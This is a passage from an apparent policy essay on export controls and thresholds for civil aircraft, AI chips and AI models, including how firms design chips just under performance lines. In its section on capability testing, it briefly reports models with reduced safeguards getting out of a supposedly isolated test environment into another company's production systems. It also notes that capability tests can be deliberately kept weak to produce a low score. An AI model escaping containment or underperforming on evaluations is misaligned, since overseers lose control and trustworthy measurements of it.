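President Pompidou of France took a personal interest in the engine and raised it with Nixon when they met in Iceland at the end of May 1973. Nixon approved the licence on two conditions: France had to sign an agreement on protecting the technology and commit not to seek new European tariffs on American aircraft. Only the first condition concerned security. According to a later White House paper in the Ford Library, the conditions kept the French out of the core altogether, partly because the core came from the bomber and partly because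 SNECMA had little technology to offer in exchange.

The first complete CFM56 engine ran in Ohio in June 1974. Airlines have since bought more than 30,000 CFM56s, several times as many as GE's estimate implied. CFM International, the joint venture that the White House nearly prevented, later made the C919's engine.

### After September 2001

On 11 September 2001 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people by using four ordinary airliners, with no military equipment, as weapons. The limits placed on German aircraft in 1922 would have made such an attack far less deadly, but only by ruling out modern airliners.

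Governments responded to the attacks by controlling who and what could get on board. US airlines had previously hired private contractors to screen passengers under federal supervision. In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over screening within a year. The TSA can issue emergency orders without public consultation and keep the details secret, and the government does not publish the list of people it bars from flying. This is much closer to security control than anything in aircraft certification. The FAA continued to regulate the aircraft, and used its ordinary powers to require stronger cockpit doors. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) counts aviation as a "security-critical" sector partly because of the attacks, and uses aviation accident investigations as one model for AI.

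Small drones have moved further towards security control than any other civil aircraft. A cheap quadcopter made for filming can also drop grenades, and both sides in Ukraine have used them that way. American officials have been at least as concerned about where drones come from, because Chinese firms, above all DJI, dominate the market and a drone can collect images and location data. Congress restricted federal purchases of Chinese drones in 2023. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones and their main components to its list of equipment it considers a national security threat. New foreign models could no longer get the radio approval they need for sale in the United States, but people could keep flying the drones they had and shops could keep selling models already approved. In January 2026 the commission exempted some drones, including ones the Pentagon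 had vetted, until the start of 2027. The FAA still sets the safety rules for flying drones, regardless of who made them.

### Why did the civil rules last?

The size of the civil market, the most popular explanation, helps explain why civil regulation was hard to reverse, but it can't fully explain how it began. By the 1970s airliners earned so much abroad that the Defense Department could not stop the CFM56 jet engine on its own. In 1979 the main producing countries signed an agreement to seek "maximum freedom" of trade in civil aircraft (lagen.nu). But the market was tiny when governments first chose how to regulate aviation. In May 1922 Germany had 225 aircraft available for civil transport, 100 of them worn-out military machines (Hansard, 1922).

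The shared interest in safe flight also explains only part of the outcome. A country needs other countries' cooperation to fly airliners over their territory, as Britain discovered in 1924, and people on the ground want to be safe from crashes. That gave rivals a reason to agree on technical standards at Chicago. But rivals also share an interest in safe reactors, and nuclear energy still came under the control of security officials.

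A separate air force probably mattered more. Countries that had one did not need to hide bombers among their airliners, and their rivals could count the bombers directly. Germany officially had no air force from 1920 to 1935, and its airliners faced the strictest limits. But Germany had also just lost a war, and the victors could impose limits on it that they would never have accepted themselves, so it is unclear whether the strict limits came from the lack of an air force or from the defeat.

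The remaining explanation is that civil and military aircraft became more different. In 1922 the differences were slight, and the German air force still used converted airliner designs as bombers in the 1930s. By the end of the Second World War, heavy bombers had bomb bays and gun turrets, which airlines had little use for. Governments could then sell civil aircraft freely while controlling military ones.

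The engine core is a useful test of this explanation. It belongs to the same industry as the rest of the airliner, serves the same market and has to meet the same safety standards, but American officials have kept it under security control because it differs so little from the core of a bomber engine. Drones also fit the explanation, since the civil and military versions can be identical. Even the CFM56 engine fits, because Nixon approved it only after GE and the government had found a way to sell it while keeping the core closed to the French.

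## How do export controls decide what may be sold, and to whom?

Officials decide almost all export cases by asking the same few questions about the product, the destination, the buyer and the intended use, although President Nixon decided the CFM56 licence himself. Congress first gave the president wide powers over exports because of war. In 1917 it let him ban shipments abroad and forbid trade with the enemy. In July 1940, when France had been defeated and the United States was still neutral, it let him stop exports of military equipment and of the tools and materials for making it. Roosevelt used this power against Japan. The Export Control Act of 1949 made such controls a routine part of peacetime government.

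An American refusal did little good if a French or German factory could fill the order, so from 1949 the United States coordinated its controls with its NATO allies, and later Japan, through CoCom. The members met in Paris, agreed on lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, and allowed exceptions only if nobody objected. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so each government enforced the lists under its own law. Krige and Daniels, in Issues in Science and Technology, describe frequent quarrels, the worst of them over gas pipeline technology for the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. The Reagan administration tried to force British, French and West German firms to break their contracts, but the European governments resisted and the administration eventually backed down.

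The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, has 42 members, including Russia. They agree on common control lists, but each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale, and none can veto another's exports. Members report certain shipments to each other twice a year. They can change the lists only by consensus, so Russia can block additions. The United States has come to rely more on its own law, which since 2018 has been the Export Control Reform Act. The Act requires the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.

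### One chip, from list to licence

Suppose that in late November 2026 Nvidia wants to ship its H200, a processor for training and running AI models, from the United States to a cloud-computing company in Shanghai. BIS's *Part 732* lists 29 numbered steps for exporters, though many concern paperwork or special cases.

Nvidia first works out which agency is in charge. The State Department licenses exports of military items, which are on the munitions list, while BIS licenses dual-use items, which are on the Commerce Control List. The H200 was designed for commercial data centres, so BIS handles it. If it were on the munitions list, Nvidia would follow the State Department's rules instead of the remaining steps. Some products are hard to classify, and officials have argued for years over which department should handle commercial satellites.

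The next step is to find the chip's classification number, which is 3A090.a. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. A server built around the chip is classified as 4A090, because category 4 covers computers. The know-how for making the chip comes under 3E001, where E stands for technology. Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mostly on its performance. Companies may classify their own products or ask BIS to do it, but they are responsible for any mistake. Goods that match no entry are classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

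For most entries, exporters then consult a chart that lists countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X means they need a licence. AI chips have their own list of destinations, which includes China because it is under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on 19 November 2026. BIS worried that buyers there might pass chips on to someone who could not have bought them directly.

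Nvidia also has to check everyone involved in the sale, including any middlemen. If one of them is under a denial order, which bars a person from American export trade, the sale probably can't go ahead, since BIS rarely makes an exception. If the buyer is on the Entity List, Nvidia needs a licence for that reason too. A listed company may try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

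A buyer who is on no list may still intend a forbidden use, such as a weapons programme or military intelligence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added another such use by requiring a licence if the exporter knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies remote access to a large amount of computing power. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, so the agency that issues an export control does not always decide what is in it.

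Several of these controls depend on what the exporter knows. BIS's general guidance does not require companies to investigate every customer, but they must ask questions when they notice a "red flag", such as a customer who declines installation that is included in the price or orders 120-volt equipment for a country that uses 220 volts. Companies also must not tell sales staff to avoid hearing about a customer's plans. The November rule is stricter for AI chips. To comply with the new data-centre control, exporters must research their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in China or another arms-embargoed country owns or controls them.

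Some exports that need a licence qualify for an exception, which lets the company export without applying for one as long as it meets the published conditions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes one that BIS created in 2023 for certain AI chips, but the H200 is too powerful to qualify. Exceptions are rarely available when the licence is required because of the buyer or the intended use.

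Nvidia therefore has to apply. Until January 2026 BIS reviewed such applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200 and less powerful chips, provided that the applicant certifies several things:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips because of the sale.
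- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received. If they have received 400,000 chips, for example, China and Macau can get at most 200,000.
- The buyer will screen its own customers so that unauthorised users cannot reach the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

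The first two conditions have little to do with who uses the chips in China. BIS justifies them as a way to stop China's computing capacity from exceeding America's, but they also help any American company waiting for chips.

BIS normally shares applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, an interagency committee chaired by the Commerce Department takes up the case. A department that objects to the result can appeal to more senior officials, then to cabinet members and finally to the president. The public does not see these discussions. If BIS intends to refuse, it tells the applicant why and gives them 20 days to reply. If it approves, it can attach conditions, and the exporter must keep records of the sale for five years.

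The H200 gets very different treatment depending on who receives it and where:

| Recipient of an H200 shipped from the United States | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| German carmaker, for its own use in Germany | No | Destination, buyer and use are all acceptable |
| Malaysian bank in Malaysia | Yes | Risk of diversion |
| American company in Malaysia, for its own use | No, if the exporter files reports | Exemption for companies with American headquarters |
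| German data centre renting a large amount of computing to a Chinese company | Yes | Chinese remote access |
| Chinese company's branch in Germany | Yes, and BIS presumes refusal | Chinese headquarters |
| Chinese company in Shanghai | Yes, reviewed case by case | Arms-embargoed destination |

The last two rows look reversed because in January BIS relaxed its policy only for users in China and Macau. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting the chip in Shanghai than in Germany.

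### Foreign colleagues, foreign factories and private letters

Under BIS's *Part 734*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing is sold or crosses a border and the person never plans to go home. The release can be a conversation, a document or a look at equipment that reveals how it works. An Indian engineer on a work visa in Ohio may watch a finished jet engine run, but the company needs a licence to explain the engine's hot-section technology to her. It needs no licence to explain the same technology to an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen, because that engineer counts as Canadian.

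However, the rule applies only when there is a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that, according to BIS in 2016, briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as one. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run but people can't easily read. BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* lists universities, high-technology laboratories, and medical and computer firms among the typical users of these licences.

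Goods made abroad can come under American control because of the parts inside them. Suppose a German machine worth €100,000 contains €20,000 of controlled American parts, or 20 per cent. For most destinations the limit is 25 per cent, so the maker can send the machine to India without considering BIS's rules. For Iran the limit is 10 per cent, so the same machine would need American permission. For some technology, any American share is enough to bring the product under control. Much hot-section know-how, for example, stays under American control even after a foreign engineer has redrawn it and mixed it with other work.

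Under the foreign direct product rules, the United States can control foreign-made goods even if they contain nothing American. It can claim control over a chip, for example, if the factory made it with certain American technology or software, or with an essential machine that was itself a product of them. The chip must also be going to a particular destination, user or use, and the seller usually has to know this. In 2020 BIS aimed such a rule at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped taking Huawei's orders. The United States did not need Taiwan's consent, and it could rely on TSMC to comply because TSMC needed American chipmaking equipment.

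Allies have long resented this kind of reach. Krige and Daniels quote a 1984 memo in which ICL, a British computer maker, complained of American "technological imperialism". ICL suspected that controls made in the name of security were protecting American firms' lead over their Western competitors.

An "is informed" letter tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. An official can give the notice orally, as long as a written version follows within two working days. BIS has to connect the letter to a risk that its regulations cover, such as a military use, but it does not have to publish a rule, add the product to the control list or tell the company's competitors. In late summer 2022, it used letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China, several weeks before it published rules for the whole industry. The Commerce Department sent one to the AI company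 Anthropic in June 2026. A letter is quick and gives buyers little time to stockpile, but a competitor that has not received one may still be free to sell a similar product.

### The Bucy report

Know-how became central to the control system only in the 1970s, in large part because of a 1976 report by a Defense Department task force under Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Bucy's group thought that design and manufacturing know-how mattered more than finished products. Soviet engineers who learned how to make computers, instead of just buying an American one, could build thousands and then improve the design. The group was therefore most worried about sales that involved teaching, such as complete factories, joint ventures and training programmes. It put little faith in buyers' promises about how they would use what they bought.

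The report also played down reverse engineering, though the Soviet copies of Britain's Nene and Derwent jet engines are evidence against that view. The argument is more convincing for chips, because a finished chip reveals much less about the hundreds of steps needed to make it.

Bucy's recommendations suited the Defense Department. Phenomenal World points out that the department's budget had shrunk after Vietnam and that it had no real authority over trade in goods such as integrated circuits, so treating them as "military-critical" would give it a larger role. Chipmakers, including Bucy's employer, also stood to gain if officials worried less about finished products. But these interests don't make Bucy's reasoning wrong, and Congress accepted much of it. In 1979 Congress told the department to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies, with an emphasis on know-how.

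### The dispute with universities

Universities do much of their work by teaching know-how, and officials soon began to apply export rules to them. In 1980 the Commerce Department told the organisers of a small California conference on computer memory to withdraw their invitations to scientists from the Soviet bloc. The presidents of five universities, including Stanford and MIT, protested in February 1981 that the government seemed to want to restrict publications and to make universities discriminate by nationality in hiring and admissions. In August 1982 the Defense Department objected to papers at an optics conference in San Diego, and the authors withdrew about 100 of them at the last minute.

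In September 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology, but very little of it from universities or open scientific communication. The panel, which had access to secret briefings, found that most came through espionage, illegal sales and legal trade in equipment. It recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying the work that was clearly dangerous. It accepted limited controls, short of classification, for a small grey area between the two. A technology belonged in this area only if it was developing quickly, had direct military uses, would soon give the Soviet Union a significant benefit, and was not available from a less careful country.

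President Reagan's directive of September 1985, NSDD-189, dropped the panel's grey area. It said that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that if national security required control of federally funded research, the government should classify it. But the directive made an exception for restrictions in existing statutes, including export control law. Universities therefore still depended on how the export regulations defined fundamental research.

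### Where does fundamental research end?

BIS defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. The export regulations do not cover technology or software that comes from such research if the researchers intend to publish it. This exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a paper for its own confidential information or briefly delays publication to protect a patent, but not if the sponsor can stop the researchers from publishing their own results.

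The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them. If an engine maker gives a university laboratory confidential hot-section data for a study of heat-resistant alloys, the laboratory can publish its findings and discuss them with anyone, but it needs a licence before an Indian graduate student on the project may see the company's data. The exclusion also doesn't cover physical objects, so the laboratory may need a licence to send a prototype abroad even after publishing a full description of it.

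BIS's test depends on how open the knowledge is, not how dangerous it is. If two laboratories make the same discovery, and one plans to publish it while the other keeps it as a trade secret, only the second has controlled technology. This gives researchers a rule they can apply themselves and spares officials from judging the military value of every paper, though it seems backwards to anyone who thinks of export control as a way to keep dangerous knowledge from rivals. Leaving published work alone also avoids many of the free-speech disputes that controls on knowledge can cause.

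The Corson panel's evidence is also dated. It concerned the Soviet Union, whose civilian industry was often poor at turning published science into products. China's is much better at this, so the panel's finding is weak evidence of how much Chinese firms gain from American research. That is a fair argument for narrowing the exclusion. But the United States also learns more from Chinese science than it did from Soviet science, and tighter rules would exclude many researchers who work in American laboratories. Krige and Daniels argue that the country needs more foreign talent for its chip controls to succeed.

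The 2018 clause on emerging technologies has made the boundary harder to maintain. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) reports that BIS responded to the law by naming fourteen categories of technology as candidates for control. It adds that a technology in early development is difficult to monitor but in other ways easier to control than one that companies have already sold widely. That gives officials a reason to act early, when much of the work is still in university laboratories and researchers are most likely to publish it. If they do publish, the exclusion prevents BIS from controlling their results at the stage when a control might be most effective.

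## What happens when a control depends on a performance number?

A finished chip is easier to control than an idea because officials can measure it. They can set a performance threshold above which a control applies, and exporters can check the product's data sheet against it. The Allies set such thresholds for German aircraft in 1922, and American officials have since set them for computers, AI chips and AI models.

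An exporter can tell in minutes whether its product exceeds a performance threshold. Companies with equivalent products get the same answer, and nobody has to guess what a foreign buyer is planning. But governments want to stop rivals from using computers to design warheads or break codes, and a computer's speed in operations per second is only a proxy for how useful it would be for that. The proxy works only as long as faster computers are more useful to a military and rivals can't get the same performance some other way.

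### Computer limits from 1993 to 2006

In the 1990s the United States limited computer exports by computing speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit was 195 MTOPS in 1993. Presidents revised it seven times, and by January 2002 it had reached 190,000. GAO, Congress's audit office, called this a nearly thousandfold increase.

From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan were in the first tier and needed no licences. Iran and Iraq were in the fourth and could buy almost nothing. The limits below, which come mainly from reports by GAO and the Commerce Department, are for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel.

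| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so a single chip exceeded the military limit of 1996. In 1999 Apple had already run a television advertisement that showed its new desktop computer surrounded by tanks and said the government had classified it as a weapon. Manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS widely by early 2001, and the White House set the new limit just above that, at 28,000. Congress had imposed a waiting period on such changes, so part of the increase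 took effect only months later, as the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) explains.

By then officials were setting the number according to what computers would soon be on sale, rather than by military danger. Congress had required the president to justify each increase by discussing every significant military use of the computers it would release from control. A government-sponsored study had found 172 military applications run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's report covered 22 of them, according to GAO. Some of the 172 would no doubt have run on slower machines too, so the total overstates how many uses the new limit made possible. Still, nobody had worked out what China or Russia would gain.

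Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster. In May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. That was two and a half times the limit set more than a year later. An Indian computing centre on the Entity List advertised its own cluster design. GAO concluded in December 2000 that a system for controlling individual machines was ineffective.

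Officials disagreed about how well a cluster could replace a single large computer. Staff at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis found that a cluster did not match a stand-alone machine, while the State Department thought clusters had made the controls pointless. Both had a point, because a cluster does well on a problem that splits into separate pieces but badly when its processors must constantly exchange results.

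MTOPS was a poor measure of even a single machine's performance because it depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly data could reach the processor from memory. In December 1997, a group of officials, academics and company experts found that the performance of delivered computers differed from their MTOPS ratings by as much as a factor of two.

The last big increase shows how an industry can influence the number. In August 2001 a coalition of computer companies asked for a higher limit. The White House agreed to 190,000 MTOPS and justified the increase by telling Congress that ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO called the companies and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get a comparable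 product from suppliers outside the control. Its officials said that industry had made its case informally.

In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts operations on 64-bit numbers, the long numbers that scientific work needs. It gives vector processors, which work on many numbers at once, three times the weight of other processors. The new metric measured scientific computers better, but BIS had to keep raising the new limit too.

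### Chips built to fit under the line

In October 2022 BIS set a line for AI chips. Its measure, later named total processing performance (TPP), is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number a chip processes. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length roughly cancels out that difference. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

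| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Share of the 4,800 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 104 per cent |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 330 per cent |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 49 per cent |

The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 exchanged data at exactly 600, so BIS had evidently set both thresholds with that chip in mind. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same TPP as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800. Chinese companies could buy both new chips legally for about a year.

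In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange condition, so the A800 and H800 needed licences. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have replaced one large chip with a cluster of small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800. Data-centre chips needed a licence at a TPP of 4,800, or as low as 1,600 if they were dense enough. Milder rules applied from 2,400 for less dense chips, and from 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2.

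Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its area is about 814 square millimetres:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

It therefore avoided both bands. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, had a TPP of about 5,285, while the slower version sold to Chinese gamers had a TPP of about 4,707.

All of this was legal and arguably what BIS had asked for, since a company that slows its chip to stay below the line is obeying the rule. The H20 exposed a different weakness, which is that TPP, like MTOPS before it, did not account for memory. The H20 does much less arithmetic than the H100 but moves data to and from memory faster, at about 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. A chip running a finished AI model often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating, so the H20 was better at this work than one would expect from its TPP. When BIS relaxed its policy in January 2026, it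 limited case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and also set a limit on memory speed.

### The 10^26 line for AI models

Governments have measured AI models by the number of computing operations used to train them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mostly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law on frontier models uses the 10^26 threshold, as did a short-lived federal rule on exporting model weights.

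A single H100 at full speed would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, while a data centre with 100,000 of them at 40 per cent of full speed would need about a month. Developers have to plan and pay for that much computing long in advance, which helps a regulator. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the state wants a definition that uses a simple test, lets developers tell before training whether the law covers them, and lets outsiders verify the answer.

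The 10^26 threshold does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third. Developers have records of the compute they used for training, but Our World in Data notes that about half the notable models in the research group Epoch AI's database have no training compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

The number is also a doubtful measure of danger. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) objected that such thresholds falsely equate computing power with capability. They pointed out that almost no model passed the threshold at the time, and that a small model built for one military task could be more effective at it than a large general one. Defenders can answer that the threshold was only meant as a first filter to pick out the few models worth examining, but it fails at that too if it misses dangerous ones.

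Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. If that held from October 2023, the training needed to match a model that took 10^26 operations at that time would have shrunk as follows:

operations needed after t years = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

- **October 2024:** 1.7 × 10^25
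- **October 2025:** 2.8 × 10^24
- **October 2026:** 4.6 × 10^23

The computing needed for a given capability is estimated to halve about every 4.6 months. At that rate, three years after a computing threshold is set, a developer could match the models it was meant to catch while using less than 1/200 of the threshold amount. The estimate is uncertain, and efficiency may not improve equally at every scale. But even if the requirement fell only threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, which is too fast for a legislature to follow.

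Lawmakers have to keep lowering the threshold if they want to catch models at a fixed level of danger, but they probably have to raise it if they want to catch only the leading models. Our World in Data puts the growth in training computation at roughly 4.3-fold a year and cites an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Officials only ever raised the old computer limits, because they had settled for controlling whatever was not yet on general sale.

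The threshold of 10^26 training operations no longer reliably identifies the leading models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's largest models may still have crossed the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. California's law counts those stages too, so a Claude model below the threshold is not a "frontier model" under that law, whatever it can do, although Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" if any of its models is above it.

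The same post calls the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a developer can reach the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, some clusters capable of training frontier models may be too small to be monitored.

### Changing the number, or the measure

The obvious remedy is to update the number regularly. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's department must recommend whether to change the definition, but only the legislature can change it. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general use regulations to adjust who was covered. Legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). Their caution is understandable, because an official who can change a number can use it to spare a favoured company or catch a disliked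 one. But removing the power also makes the law slower to update. The Itanium servers showed another problem with fast updates, which is that the people who know most about next year's products also want to sell them.

Lawmakers could also set the threshold by spending. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A company's total spending is harder to reduce through clever training than the computing used for one model. But accountants can move costs between affiliates or years, and the rule would cover a rich company with a harmless model but might miss a small company with a dangerous one.

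In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The usual measure is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower figure means better prediction. Developers would agree not to go below an agreed perplexity until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity reflects improvements in the efficiency of that first stage.

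A limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would miss gains from later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. A perplexity limit would push developers to put more effort into that stage.

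Developers could also cheat more directly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, write that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because ordinary text contains Zs, such a model would predict it badly and look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other proposals for slowing development.

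### Testing what a model can do

A capability test measures the danger itself, or something much closer to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates estimates how much the model helps. Several developers have published frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities they would consider intolerable without strong safeguards. A government could use a similar list to decide which models to control, and a model with a listed capability would be covered however little computing had gone into it.

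A test can show that a model can do something much more easily than it can show that the model can't. A company that wants a low score can give the testers little time, or have them use the model clumsily. Even an honest tester has to decide how much computing to let the model use while it works. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some recent models keep improving when users give them far more computing per task than they ever had in training, which makes dangerous capabilities much harder to rule out. A model could pass a test and still show a dangerous capability when a foreign intelligence agency runs it with more computing than the tester used.

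Scores are also hard to turn into a legal threshold. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI has no scale like degrees Celsius, where each additional unit is the same increase. A rule that applied above 150 on some index would depend heavily on which tasks the index's designers had chosen.

Outside testers can reduce the risk of relying on companies to assess themselves, but they need the company's cooperation. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR had unusually good access and could publish its main conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The company may well have been right, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. A government could abuse the same kind of secrecy by announcing that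 a model had failed a test that officials would not describe.

Tests also come late, because the developer has usually built all or much of a model before anyone can test it, and by then someone could steal the weights. Testing can also go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment, and they got into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, blame the people who removed the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment, which suggests that testers could avoid such accidents with better containment. A computing threshold avoids most of these problems because it applies before training is finished. This is probably the best argument for keeping a threshold alongside the tests and setting it low enough that some harmless models are tested unnecessarily.

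### Leaving it to officials

Officials can also decide each case without setting a threshold, so that companies have no limit to design just below. In April 2025 the US government informed Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, citing the chip's memory and data-exchange speeds, although the chip was below every published threshold.

That freedom is easy to misuse. When the government let H20 sales resume, President Trump said in August 2025 that Nvidia would give it 15 per cent of the revenue in return. American export law forbids charging a fee for processing a licence application. Whether or not the payment counts as such a fee, it was unrelated to how the Chinese military might use the chip. Companies can also game this kind of system by lobbying the people who decide, and the largest companies are best placed to do so.

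Case-by-case decisions also give people little warning. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without notice or contractual remedy. With a published threshold, they might have anticipated the order, and other developers would have had a number to compare with their next models.

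## What have export controls achieved, and why were some withdrawn?

A government can draw its line in exactly the right place and still gain nothing, if the rival buys the same product elsewhere or could not have used it anyway. To judge a control, one would want to know how long it delayed the rival, what it cost at home, and how much business it handed to new suppliers abroad. Each of these is a difference between what happened and what would have happened without the control, and nobody can observe the second part. For delay it looks like this:

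delay = date the rival gets the capability − date it would have got it without the control

An export control's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a rival's chips are eight years behind but would have been seven years behind under free trade, the control added one year to the gap. The harm from a control is hard to measure for the same reason. An exporter that loses a foreign order may have lost it to a cheaper competitor rather than because of the control, and a new foreign supplier may have started because of the control or because of a subsidy its government had already planned.

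### Did CoCom slow the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union was behind the United States in computer technology. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates when each side first delivered equivalent civilian products. The American lead was at least three years in internal memory, four to six in microprocessors and about ten in magnetic disks.

Most of the reasons the CIA gave for the Soviet lag were problems within the Soviet system. Central planners could not react when a design changed, secrecy was so strict that institutes repeated each other's work, and managers cared more about quotas than quality. A year later, the agency put the lag in semiconductors at eight to nine years and judged export controls only "possibly" a factor, according to Merton in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*.

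The CIA report also describes a case in which a Western ally did sell the technology. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which suited missiles because it withstands radiation. The factory was rated at 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, about 4 per cent of its rated output for that period. According to the CIA's information, the cause was poor Soviet metals. The sale included full documentation and was the kind that the Bucy report had warned about most strongly. This is only one factory, though, and the CIA thought that others like it could close a particular gap for a while.

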